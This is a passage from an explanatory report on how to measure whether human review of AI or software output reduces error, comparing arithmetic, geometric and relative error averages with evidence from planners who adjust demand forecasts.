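It needs no history and no units, and it directly answers whether the reviewer made the miss bigger or smaller. The difficulty is how to average the ratios. In forecasting, the arithmetic mean of such ratios is called MRAE, the median MdRAE and the geometric mean GMRAE:

MRAE = (1/n) × Σ ρᵢ,

GMRAE = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ)^(1/n) = exp[(1/n) × Σ ln ρᵢ].

For the three tasks they are 1.08, 0.75 and 0.91. The arithmetic mean rises by 8%, the same as MAPE, because the AI's error happens to be 20% of every true value, so both measures weight the tasks identically. The median, like MdAPE, ignores how large or small the values away from the middle are. A count of the tasks that improved, here two out of three, ignores this too.

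### Why the arithmetic mean of ratios favours the benchmark

Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, show that the arithmetic mean of error ratios can favor whichever method is the benchmark. In their example, a reviewer halves one error and doubles another. Dividing the reviewer's errors by the AI's gives ratios of 1/2 and 2, with a mean of 1.25, so review seems to have raised the error by 25%. Dividing the AI's errors by the reviewer's gives 2 and 1/2, which have the same mean, so the AI seems to be 25% worse than the reviewer.

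The same defect appears in the three-task example. Reviewed output looks 8% worse when AI alone is the benchmark, but AI alone looks 28% worse when the roles are swapped (the ratios are then 0.5, 2 and 1.33).

This happens because a ratio can fall from 1 only as far as 0 but can rise without limit. Cutting an error from A to B gives a reward of 1 − B/A, while raising it from B to A gives a penalty of A/B − 1, which is always larger. For example, a tenfold increase in error gives a penalty of 9, but reversing it gives a reward of only 0.9.

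Davydenko and Fildes point out that MASE has this bias too, because it is an arithmetic mean of ratios to the naive forecast's error. A MASE above 1 therefore doesn't prove that a method is worse than the naive forecast. The bias affects only comparisons with the method in the denominator, so an evaluator can avoid it by scaling both the AI's errors and the reviewer's by the same naive forecast's error and then comparing the two MASE figures. Scaling the reviewer's errors by the AI's biases the comparison against the reviewer.

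Taking the arithmetic mean of ratios favors the new method when the ratios compare scores instead of errors, because a large ratio is then good. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports an average gain of 36.1% over direct prompting, calculated as the arithmetic mean of relative changes in benchmark scores. It notes that a pair with a small baseline score can contribute a large change.

### Fleming and Wallace's argument for the geometric mean

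The standard solution comes from computer engineering. Engineers compare computers by running several programs on each and dividing each running time by a reference machine's time for the same program. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued that these ratios should be averaged with the geometric mean. It gives equal weight to reciprocal changes, such as a doubling and a halving, and it ranks the machines in the same order whichever one is the reference.

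One of their examples, reprinted in Smith's *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), includes a processor X that takes 20 and 40 units of time on two programs and a processor Y that takes 10 and 80. Y's times relative to X's are 1/2 and 2, and X's relative to Y's are 2 and 1/2. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.25 in both cases, which makes whichever processor is the reference look faster, while the geometric mean is 1, which makes the two look equal.

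A short proof shows that only the geometric mean will do. Suppose we want an average M of three ratios with these properties:

- if all the ratios are equal, M is that ratio;
- the order of the tasks does not matter;
- averages chain together, so that if one method's average error is 0.8 of a second method's, and the second's is 0.5 of a third's, then the first's is 0.4 of the third's.

The ratios can be listed in three orders, (ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃), (ρ₂, ρ₃, ρ₁) and (ρ₃, ρ₁, ρ₂), which all have the same average M because order does not matter. Multiplying the three lists position by position gives a new list whose entries are all ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃, so its average is ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃. With this kind of average, multiplying lists also multiplies their averages, so the new list's average is M³. M is therefore the cube root of ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃, which is the geometric mean. The same steps work for any number of tasks.

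This argument is strong if one accepts that the quantity to average is a ratio. In the three-task example, the average is 0.91 for reviewed output relative to AI alone and 1.10 for AI alone relative to reviewed output. These are reciprocals, as they should be.

### AvgRelMAE

Davydenko and Fildes recommend averaging in two steps. The evaluator first groups the errors by series, such as all the monthly forecasts for one product, and calculates an ordinary MAE before and after review for each. Then the evaluator takes the geometric mean of the ratios of these MAEs, weighting each series by its number of forecasts nᵢ:

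ρᵢ = MAEᵢ of reviewed output / MAEᵢ of AI alone,

AvgRelMAE = exp[Σ nᵢ ln ρᵢ / Σ nᵢ].

A value of 0.90 means that review cut the MAE by 10% on average. With one forecast per series, the formula reduces to GMRAE.

Averaging the errors within each group first keeps large mistakes visible. Suppose the AI misses by 2 on each of four similar tasks, and the reviewer misses by 1, 1, 1 and 9. The geometric mean of the four ratios is 0.87, which looks like an improvement, but the MAE rises from 2 to 3, so the ratio of MAEs is 1.5. Averaging first also makes zeros less of a problem, because the ratio of MAEs is zero or undefined only if all of the AI's errors or all of the reviewer's errors in a group are zero. Davydenko and Fildes found that the distortion from small groups becomes negligible once a series has more than four forecasts.

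AvgRelMAE weights each series by its number of forecasts. In the three-task example, with ratios of 2, 0.5 and 0.75, it would be 0.91 if each series had 6 forecasts, but 1.11 if the small series had 12 and the others 6 each. This weighting makes sense if each forecast matters equally, but it also lets a task count for more simply because an organisation does it often.

Current AI research uses similar measures. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasting models on 100 tasks. It divides each model's MASE on a task by that of a simple seasonal forecast, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on predicting how 682 AI training runs would turn out. Some runs tracked a loss and others a reward, in different units, so the paper divides each model's MAE by that of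 a forecast that repeats the last observed value. It takes the geometric mean of the ratios within each group of runs and then across groups, so that a group with many runs does not dominate. Both papers report 1 minus the geometric mean, which they call a skill score. In the three-task example, reviewed output would have a skill score of 0.09 relative to AI alone.

### The case against the geometric mean

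Multiplying the ratios of the reviewer's error to the AI's error across tasks fails when any error is zero. If the reviewer corrects one wrong estimate exactly, the ratio for that task is 0, so the whole product is 0 and the reviewer appears perfect, no matter what happened on the other tasks. If the AI was exactly right and the reviewer spoiled the answer, the ratio is infinite. If the reviewer left a correct answer alone, it is 0/0. These cases are common in review, especially for counts and other whole numbers.

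Researchers handle the zeros in several ways. Shchur and colleagues limit every ratio to between 0.01 and 100. *This Time is Different* uses a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every value before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues score only the 133 of 150 reinforcement-learning runs whose logged values changed after the part given to the models, because repeating the last value would forecast the other 17 perfectly.

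The choice of patch can affect the geometric mean more than the data do. Suppose the reviewer in the three-task example had got the middle estimate exactly right, so that the ratios were 2, 0 and 0.75. The geometric mean is then 0. It is 0.25 if the evaluator replaces the zero with 0.01, 0.46 with a shift of 0.1, and 0.74 with a shift of 1. All four values show an improvement, but its apparent size depends mostly on the patch.

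The geometric mean also penalises rare large errors very weakly. Suppose the AI's error is 1 on each of ten tasks, and the reviewer halves it on nine of them but multiplies it by 100 on the tenth. The geometric mean of the errors falls from 1 to 0.85, a 15% improvement, while total error rises from 10 to 104.5. If review is meant to prevent disasters, a reviewer who causes them could still score well on this measure.

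Davydenko and Fildes, who favour the geometric mean of MAEs, use a subtler example to argue against taking the geometric mean of individual errors. Method A's errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces many values near zero and occasional very large ones. Method B's errors follow a normal distribution. Both distributions have a variance of 3, so the methods have equal RMSEs. Yet in a million simulated pairs of errors, the geometric mean of A's absolute errors was about 0.69 times that of B's, so A appeared 31% better.

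From the formulas for the two distributions, A's MAE is 0.80 times B's. Method A is equal to B by RMSE, 20% better by MAE and 31% better by the geometric mean, because each successive measure gives less weight to A's occasional large errors. When Davydenko and Fildes lowered B's variance to 2.5, A became 10% worse by RMSE but remained 24% better by the geometric mean.

Finally, the geometric mean treats small and large tasks alike. Doubling an error from 2 to 4 cancels halving one from 200 to 100. Smith's reply to Fleming and Wallace is based on this point. He argued that a computer should be judged by how long it takes to finish the work, and that the geometric mean is consistent across reference machines but "consistently wrong". With Fleming and Wallace's own weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two programs in the example, processor X takes 28 units of time on average and Y takes 38. Y is 36%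 slower than X and the slowest of the three processors, but it is the fastest by the weighted geometric mean.

Smith's rule was to add up the times before dividing. In another of his examples, one computer takes 1 second on the first program and 1,000 on the second, and another takes 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, although their total times are 1,001 and 110 seconds. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, discusses a comparison with the same 9.1-fold gap and notes that the machines would take the same total time only if people ran the first program 100 times as often as the second.

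Smith acknowledges that Fleming and Wallace did not dispute totals as the right summary when the raw times matter. The two sides disagree about what a ratio is for. If a unit of error matters equally in every task, Smith is right, and the three-task reviewer reduced the total error by 26%, from 222 units to 164. If we want only the typical proportional effect of review on a task, the geometric mean gives that, and the figure is 9%.

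### Choosing the measure from the cost of errors

Gneiting argues that evaluators should either tell forecasters in advance how they will be scored or ask them for a specific quantity, rather than pick a measure for its general virtues. If they ask for a quantity, such as the mean or median of the forecaster's probability distribution, they should use a measure that gives that quantity the best expected score.

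He simulates what happens otherwise, with three forecasters predicting a volatile asset value 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true mean each day. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

| | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
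| Mean absolute percentage error, as a multiple of the true value | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing, beats the statistician on two of the three measures. The percentage errors are enormous because the true value is often almost zero. The statistician loses narrowly on absolute error because she reported the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median gets an MAE of 0.86 and easily beats the pessimist. A company that asks reviewers for their "best estimate" and then scores them by MAPE may be making the same mistake of mismatching the estimate and the measure.

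Costs can also settle the dispute over how to scale errors. Most of the measures above implicitly weight a unit of error on each task. MAE gives it the same weight on every task. MAPE weights it by 1/yᵢ, so in the three-task example a unit of error on the smallest task counts 100 times as much as one on the largest. MASE weights it by 1/sᵢ, and the arithmetic mean of relative errors weights it by one over the AI's error. An organisation that knows what a unit of error actually costs on each task can use those costs as weights instead.

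Suppose the three quantities are a hospital's orders for a rare drug, a common drug and boxes of gloves, and a unit of error costs $50, $1 and $0.10 respectively. The AI's errors cost 100 + 20 + 20 = $140, and the errors after review cost 200 + 10 + 15 = $225. Review did harm, so MAPE gave the correct direction. If every unit of error cost $1, the totals would be $222 before review and $164 after, and MAE would give the correct result.

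With the geometric mean, the weight of each added unit of error depends on how much error is already there, so an increase from 1 to 2 counts as much as an increase from 100 to 200. Real losses from error rarely grow this way, so the geometric mean is better suited to describing how much review typically changes errors than to deciding whether review is worthwhile.

| How errors cost the organisation | Measure that fits |
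|---|---|
| Every unit of error costs the same on every task | MAE or total absolute error |
| A unit costs more on some tasks, and the prices are known | Absolute error weighted by price |
| One large miss is much worse than several small ones | Squared error, or RMSE |
| The cost depends on the miss as a share of the true value | MAPE, with true values well above zero |
| Too low and too high have different costs | Absolute error with a separate price for each direction |
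| No prices are known, and each series counts in proportion to its number of forecasts | AvgRelMAE |

In stock control, ordering too much and ordering too little often have different costs. If each unit short costs four times as much as each surplus unit, the best order is one that will meet demand 80% of the time, which is well above the median. If a surplus unit costs $1 and a reviewer changes an AI's order from 200 units too many to 150 too few, the cost rises from $200 to $600, but every symmetric measure would show an improvement because the error is smaller.

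Many organisations don't know these prices, but evidence suggests that the choice of error measure often matters less than theory implies. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which different measures produced only small differences in the average ranking of forecasting methods. This is somewhat reassuring for people choosing between methods that differ consistently over many series. Review is a harder case, because reviewers leave many outputs alone, change others a little and a few a lot, and may help on large tasks while harming small ones. On data from one manufacturer, these same measures gave opposite results on whether its staff's revisions helped.

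An evaluator without prices can at least choose a main measure before seeing the results and report both MAE and AvgRelMAE. If AvgRelMAE improves but MAE worsens, the reviewer has probably made some large errors worse, and someone should look at those tasks before deciding anything.

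## Evidence from people who revise computer forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods have reviewed machine output for decades. Every month, or every week in retail, software forecasts demand for each product from its past sales. Planners then review the forecasts, usually in a meeting with people from sales, marketing and production, and change the ones they disagree with. They may know about a promotion or a lost customer that the software has no record of. A few weeks later, the company finds out how much it sold.

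The software's forecast corresponds to AI output alone, the planners' final figure corresponds to reviewed output, and both can be scored against the same sales figure. Few other kinds of review produce such clean data. Yet researchers disagreed for years about whether the planners helped, partly because studies used different error measures.

### Four companies and 35 countries

The early evidence on individual products came from a single British healthcare company, which Mathews and Diamantopoulos studied in a series of papers between 1986 and 1992. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), managers were good at picking out inaccurate forecasts, and their revisions improved accuracy overall but made the forecasts too optimistic.

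Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. On average, planners' adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones.

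*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives the errors by direction. The MAPE figures leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

| | Adjustments | MAPE before and after | MdAPE before and after | Moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Three manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
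| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 21% |

At the three manufacturers, upward adjustments raised MAPE by 10.5 points and downward adjustments lowered it by 20.3. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports a net gain of 3.6 points, which is the average weighted by the number of adjustments in each direction. It also reports that if the planners had been barred from raising forecasts, their adjustments would have lowered MAPE by over 20 points, but this averages only the downward adjustments. Averaged over all the forecasts the planners had adjusted, the gain would be about 9 points.

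Fildes and Goodwin sat in on the review meetings and offer plausible explanations for the pattern. Planners seemed to make many small adjustments to show that they were still doing their job. A large change takes some courage, so planners tend to make one only when they have solid information. Upward changes often reflected the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. The drug company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

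When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they were often estimating a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops would not run out. This helps explain why their upward adjustments look so inaccurate. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 as a safe amount to stock, and the researchers then scored the 550 as a prediction of sales. Instructions may not prevent this. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports that forecasters in earlier laboratory experiments took account of targets for keeping goods in stock, even when they were clearly told to give the most likely demand and were paid for accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, with 313 participants, sales promotions strengthened the effect when the targets were high.

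Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, found much less favorable results, with experts' forecasts at best as good as the model's and more often worse. Their data was a very large database of forecasts for pharmaceutical products that experts in 35 countries had adjusted. They attributed the poor results to experts giving too much weight to their own contribution.

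### One manufacturer, opposite answers

Davydenko and Fildes suspected that the error measures caused much of the disagreement. They used an extended dataset from one of the four companies, a European supplier of household and personal care products. It covered 412 products from March 2004 to July 2007 and included 6,882 cases with the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual demand. Planners had changed 4,779 (69%) of the software's forecasts, raising 3,394 and lowering 1,385. The typical increase was about 51%, compared with about 25% for the typical cut.

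The table shows the error before and after adjustment, or the ratio of the two. It covers only the forecasts that the planners changed.

| Measure | Upward | Downward | All adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% | 47.9% → 56.9% |
| MAPE without the most extreme 2% | 31.0% → 40.6% | 48.7% → 30.1% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
| MdAPE | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% | 25.0% → 20.0% |
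| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| Error divided by average demand | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| AvgRelMAE | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Judged by AvgRelMAE, the planners reduced the forecast error by 10%, but a manager who saw only MAPE would conclude that they had made the forecasts much worse. Lowering forecasts helped on every measure, by around 30% on most of them. The results for raising forecasts differ between measures, and because 71% of the adjustments were upward, the overall results differ too.

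The same measure can show either a gain or a loss from the same adjustments. Davydenko (2010), in the conference poster *How to Measure the Quality of Demand Forecasts Efficiently*, reports MASE for what appear to be the same adjustments as in the later paper, since the trimmed MAPE and MdAPE figures are identical. MASE rises from 1.00 to 1.02 in the poster but falls from 0.96 to 0.90 in the later paper. The software's score of exactly 1.00 suggests that the poster divides every error by the software's own average error, whereas the later paper divides by the error of a naive forecast. Dividing by the software's error biases an arithmetic mean of ratios in the software's favour, and here the bias was enough to make a gain look like a loss.

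Davydenko and Fildes also counted how often the planners' changes improved the forecasts. Of 6,882 forecasts, the planners left 2,103 unchanged, moved 2,730 closer to actual demand and changed 2,049 without bringing them closer. Their success rate was therefore 57.1% of the adjusted forecasts, with 53.5% for those they raised and 66.1% for those they lowered. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 55.7% to 58.5% for the overall rate. That is probably too narrow, because it assumes that every adjustment is independent, and a planner who misjudges a product one month may well misjudge it again the next.

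The evidence therefore strongly supports the downward adjustments but only weakly supports the upward ones, where 3,394 interventions produced a 4% gain and a success rate a little above half. Davydenko and Fildes make a good case that MAPE is misleading here, but AvgRelMAE doesn't give more weight to products that sell more or earn more, so a 10% improvement in it need not mean that the company held 10% less surplus stock or saved any money.

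### Why percentage errors count against upward adjustments

Suppose software forecasts sales of 100 units in each of three months, and a planner who expects a promotion to work raises all three forecasts to 150. The promotion works in two of the months.

| Actual sales | Error before | Error after | Percentage error before | Percentage error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
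| 200 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 60 | 40 | 90 | 67% | 150% |
| Average | 80 | 63 | 56% | 67% |

The planner cut the average miss by 21% but raised MAPE by 11 points. MAPE divides each miss by that month's sales, so it gives less weight to misses in months with high sales, which is when raising a forecast helps. Saving 50 units in each good month lowers that month's percentage error by only 25 points, while adding 50 units in the bad month raises its error by 83. When a planner lowers a forecast, the improvements come in months with low sales, so MAPE exaggerates them.

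This pattern was strong in the manufacturer's data. For each product, Davydenko and Fildes calculated the rank correlation between actual demand and the improvement from adjustment. A value of 1 would mean that higher demand always came with a bigger improvement, and −1 that it always came with a smaller one. The correlation averaged 0.47 for upward adjustments and −0.44 for downward ones.

The median error in the three-month example falls from 50% to 25%, just as MdAPE improved in the real data, but the median doesn't reflect how large the miss was in the bad month. Franses and Legerstee used the root mean square percentage error, which squares the percentage errors before averaging them and so is even more sensitive to the bad month than MAPE. In the example, it rises from 56% to 89%.

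The measure alone could therefore produce a conclusion like theirs, but their conclusion may still be right. Their experts were forecasting sales of medicines, not household products, and may have been worse at adjusting computer forecasts.

A second dataset shows the same distortion in a milder form. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) examined 3,012 forecasts for 254 products at a consumer goods company. Adjustments helped overall on every measure used. For upward adjustments, MAPE barely changed, from 26.0% to 26.1%, while the weighted geometric mean of the MAE ratios showed a 12% improvement.

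Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) provide the most recent pooled evidence. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, they applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy. Planners showed little sign of making good use of information the software lacked, and seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or weak cues.

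Companies differ widely from the average. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a 2023 version of the analysis in which the figure for improved accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets. This figure is apparently the share of products whose forecasts improved.

### How a well-informed planner can still add error

Franses and Legerstee's finding that experts give themselves too much weight has a simple mathematical interpretation. Let e be the software's error (forecast minus actual sales) and a the planner's adjustment, so that the final error is e + a. The mean squared error after adjustment is

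mean of (e + a)² = mean of e² + mean of a² + 2 × mean of (e × a).

The second term is always positive, so it adds to the error whenever the planner adjusts a forecast. Only the last term can offset this increase, and it is negative when the planner tends to lower forecasts that the software set too high and raise those it set too low.

Let A be the mean of a², and let B be minus the mean of e × a. The full adjustment changes the mean squared error by A − 2B, so it helps only if B is more than half of A. If planners had made only a fraction k of each adjustment, the change would have been k²A − 2kB, which is lowest at k = B/A. Planners therefore increase the mean squared error whenever this best fraction is less than half, even if their adjustments are in the right direction on average.

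Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele use a version of this formula in the web appendix to a field experiment at a chain of spare parts shops. The experiment compared products whose forecasts the chain's merchants could override with products that the company left to the algorithm. The overrides added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, for a net reduction of 1,768. These figures give a B/A of about 0.87, which means the merchants' changes were slightly too large but the ratio was still far above the break-even point of 0.5.

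That experiment also measured profit, which is unusual. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that letting merchants override the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with automation. The appendix splits the 17,476 products by gross margin, meaning each product's profit per unit times its sales in the previous year. In the top half, overrides cut the mean squared error from 2.55 to 1.81. In the bottom half, the error was higher with overrides (2.69) than without them (2.18), but the difference could be due to chance. The top tenth of products accounted for about two thirds of the total profit gain. Overrides appear to have reduced profit in three of the four lowest tenths, though the evidence for one of these is weak.

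A chain that averaged percentage errors over all its products would have given the cheap, slow-selling ones the same weight as those that earn most of its money. Kesavan and colleagues' results suggest that people did their best work where the most money was at stake, which is encouraging for human review in general. But the study covered only one company with 24 merchants, and its results are better than those in most of the demand-planning studies.

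If planners judge direction better than size, a company can ask them only for the judgments they make well. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) analyses more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. The planners were accurate about whether to raise or lower a forecast and how far to lower it, but inaccurate about how far to raise it. A method based on this result performed about as well as more traditional forecasting methods with much less work from planners, and it saved 38% of the planning time in an online experiment. Shrinking the adjustments afterwards can also help. In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2011) found that giving experts' adjustments less weight made the experts' forecasts more accurate.

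### Forecast value added

Some companies now measure their planners' contribution routinely. The practice is called forecast value added, or FVA. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines it as the change in a performance measure that a company can attribute to one step, or one participant, in the forecasting process. The company keeps the forecast from each step and compares its error with the error of the step before. Gilliland's sample report looks like this:

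| Step | MAPE | Value added over the naive forecast | Value added over the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast (same as last period) | 50% | | |
| Software's forecast | 40% | 10 points | |
| Final forecast after human changes | 42% | 8 points | −2 points |

The last column shows the marginal value of review. A company that compared the final forecast only with the naive one would see an 8-point gain and miss that its managers' changes had lost 2 of the software's 10 points. Newell Rubbermaid, a consumer goods company, found a similar pattern. Its software improved on the naive forecast by 5 points, and human overrides lost 2 of them.

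FVA can also change how people review. Tempur-Pedic, a mattress company, had required its salespeople to adjust every forecast. A manager instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer, and they made fewer pointless changes.

Gilliland says that FVA works with any error measure and that most companies use some form of MAPE. Relying on MAPE is a serious weakness. On Davydenko and Fildes's data, it would show a loss of 9 points from the adjustments, and the company might abolish a step that reduced its average relative error by 10%. The −2 points at Newell Rubbermaid could also depend on the measure. *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added* (de Kok, 2023) proposes changing both the formula and the error measure, and analysing different patterns of error separately.

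Gilliland warns that small differences may be due to chance and that an average can hide many products whose forecasts got worse. More recent designs also measure how long people spend on review. One is *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed system for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, which would keep every version of each forecast, compare the versions on matching cases, and count the times users rightly rejected a forecast that the evidence did not support.

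### Skill scores and a stronger reference

Weather forecasters revise computer output too, and meteorologists often express the gain as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast / mean squared error of a reference forecast).

A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means the forecast was worse than the reference. The reference might be the historical average for the date, a weather model's raw output, or that output after a statistical correction.

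A forecaster's skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast. Suppose a forecaster's temperature predictions have a mean squared error of 4. If always predicting the historical average gives an error of 16, the forecaster's skill relative to that average is 0.75. If the raw weather model gives 5, the skill relative to the model is 0.20. Suppose also that the model runs 1 degree too warm on average at this weather station. Mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their average, so subtracting 1 degree from every prediction lowers the model's error from 5 to 4. The forecaster's skill relative to the corrected model is therefore 0. The forecaster improved on the raw output, but no more than this simple automatic correction would have.

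The retailer in the four-company study is a real example of this. Its planners' downward adjustments cut MAPE from 40.9% to 28.5%, but the planners were correcting forecasts that the retailer should not have been using, since repeating the previous week's sales would have given 24.5%. With MAPE in place of squared error, the planners' skill was 0.30 relative to the software and −0.16 relative to the naive forecast. The medians follow the same order, at 25.0% for the software, 20.9% for the planners and 14.7% for the naive forecast.

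Software can also correct forecasts after planners have adjusted them. In the 2025 analysis, Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing bias from the adjusted forecasts improved them. A company considering dropping review should therefore compare its planners with the best automatic process it could realistically run, as well as with its current software.

That process is getting better. The software in the older studies mostly extrapolated past sales, so anyone who knew about next month's promotion had an advantage over it. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) gives the planner's job to a language model, which revises a baseline forecast through a limited set of actions and must support each one with evidence. If such agents use the promotion calendar as well as planners do, planners will have less to add.

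Planners who review machine-learning forecasts may still improve them in some conditions. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a field experiment in retail and found that people complemented the AI best on long-range forecasts with low uncertainty. They were least likely to help with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. The 2011 study by Franses and Legerstee also found that experts did the least damage at long range, and that when their forecasts were significantly better than the model's, the gain was largest there.

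### What carries over to reviewing AI output

Almost the same record-keeping works for AI output. Anyone who saves an AI system's draft before a person edits it can later compare the two versions on the same task. Reviewers probably share some of the planners' habits. An editor may change a few words in a sound summary to show that someone has read it, just as planners tweaked forecasts that needed no change. A reviewer may also have a different goal from the evaluator. A doctor who adds cautious wording to an AI-written letter may lower its accuracy score on purpose, like the retail planners who were really setting stock levels.

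The results on upward and downward adjustments are harder to transfer because they come from optimism about sales and from quantities that can't fall below zero. AI estimates of costs or delivery times are numbers of this kind, so an evaluator could check whether reviewers are better at adjusting them in one direction than the other. Revisions to a news summary or a piece of code have no upward or downward direction, and no obvious equivalent of the size of an adjustment.

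The biggest difference between revising forecasts and reviewing AI output is that forecasts can be checked against actual sales, which are usually known within weeks and aren't a matter of opinion. Most AI output has no equivalent. No later event reveals whether a summary captured the main point of a story, so someone has to judge the versions before and after review, which costs money and introduces the judge's own errors.

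Researchers can also compare both the computer's forecast and the revised one with actual sales, even though the company used only one of them. For most decisions, they can observe only the result of the option chosen. If a doctor overrules an AI system that recommended renewing a prescription, they can see how the patient does without the drug, but not how the patient would have done with it.

Even sales figures are not completely independent of the review. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study of harms from forecasting, gives the example of a marketing team that responds to a forecast of weak demand by planning a campaign. If the campaign works, sales will exceed the original forecast, which will then look wrong even if it accurately predicted what sales would have been without the campaign.

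## Scores and pass rates on tasks of different difficulty

Evaluators mark most AI output right or wrong or give it a grade, rather than measuring a numerical error, so scores have a fixed minimum and maximum. Review can raise scores less on easy tasks, which start closer to the maximum, than on hard ones. An evaluator who combines results from easy and hard tasks therefore has to decide what counts as an equal improvement on each.

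Suppose review raises the success rate from 95% to 97% on an easy task and from 30% to 40% on a hard one. Let a be the success rate of AI alone and r the success rate after review, both as fractions. The last column pools equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and its success rate rises from 62.5% to 68.5%.

| Measure | Formula | Easy task | Hard task | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gain | 100 × (r − a) | 2 | 10 | 6 |
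| Success ratio | r / a | 1.02 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Share of errors removed | (r − a) / (1 − a) | 40% | 14% | 16% |
| Odds ratio | [r / (1 − r)] / [a / (1 − a)] | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.30 |

The odds of success are successes divided by failures, so a 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1. Review improved results more on the hard task when measured by percentage points or the success ratio, but more on the easy task when measured by errors removed or the odds ratio.

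Doctors have had the same problem for decades. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes a treatment for high blood pressure that prevented 40% of strokes among both high-risk and low-risk patients. Among high-risk patients, the stroke rate fell from 20% to 12%, so doctors had to treat 13 people to prevent one stroke. Among low-risk patients, it fell from 1.5% to 0.9%, so they had to treat 167. The paper cites two studies in which physicians' willingness to use a treatment changed with the scale used to report its effect.

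### Which decision each measure suits

Percentage points are a good measure for a manager with limited reviewer time because they give the number of extra correct outputs per 100 reviews. Each extra correct output takes 50 reviews on the easy task and 10 on the hard one. If every correct output is worth the same and every review takes equally long, the reviewers should work on the hard task.

The success ratio suits a chain of steps that must all succeed. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing is the product of their success rates, and improving one step multiplies that chance by the step's success ratio. Reviewing one hard step therefore raises the chance of finishing by a third, while reviewing one easy step raises it by 2%. Small gains compound over many steps, however, so a chain of 20 easy steps finishes 36% of the time without review and 54% of the time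 when every step is reviewed.

The share of errors removed is useful when each failure does harm and the organisation wants to know how much of it review prevents. If every wrong output leads to a complaint, review cuts complaints on the easy task by 40%, from five to three per 100 outputs. The share is a net figure, because errors that the reviewer introduces are subtracted from those corrected. A reviewer who corrects three of the five errors but spoils one right answer therefore removes 40% of errors, not 60%.

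The odds ratio is used mostly in statistical models. Counting failures instead of successes inverts it, which is not true of the success ratio. The odds ratio also has no upper limit. An odds ratio of 1.6 corresponds to an increase in the success rate from 50% to 62%, or from 95% to 96.8%.

The odds ratio is a poor number to give a manager, who may read 1.56 as 56% more successes when the true increase is 33%. When tasks are pooled, it can also fall outside the range of the ratios for the separate tasks. In the table, the pooled odds ratio of 1.30 is lower than the ratio for either task, while the other three measures give a pooled value between the two. Colnet and colleagues give an example where a drug's odds ratio is about 0.17 for women and for men but 0.26 for everyone together, even though the treated and untreated groups contain the same proportion of women. Averaging odds ratios over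 tasks therefore doesn't generally give the odds ratio for the whole workload.

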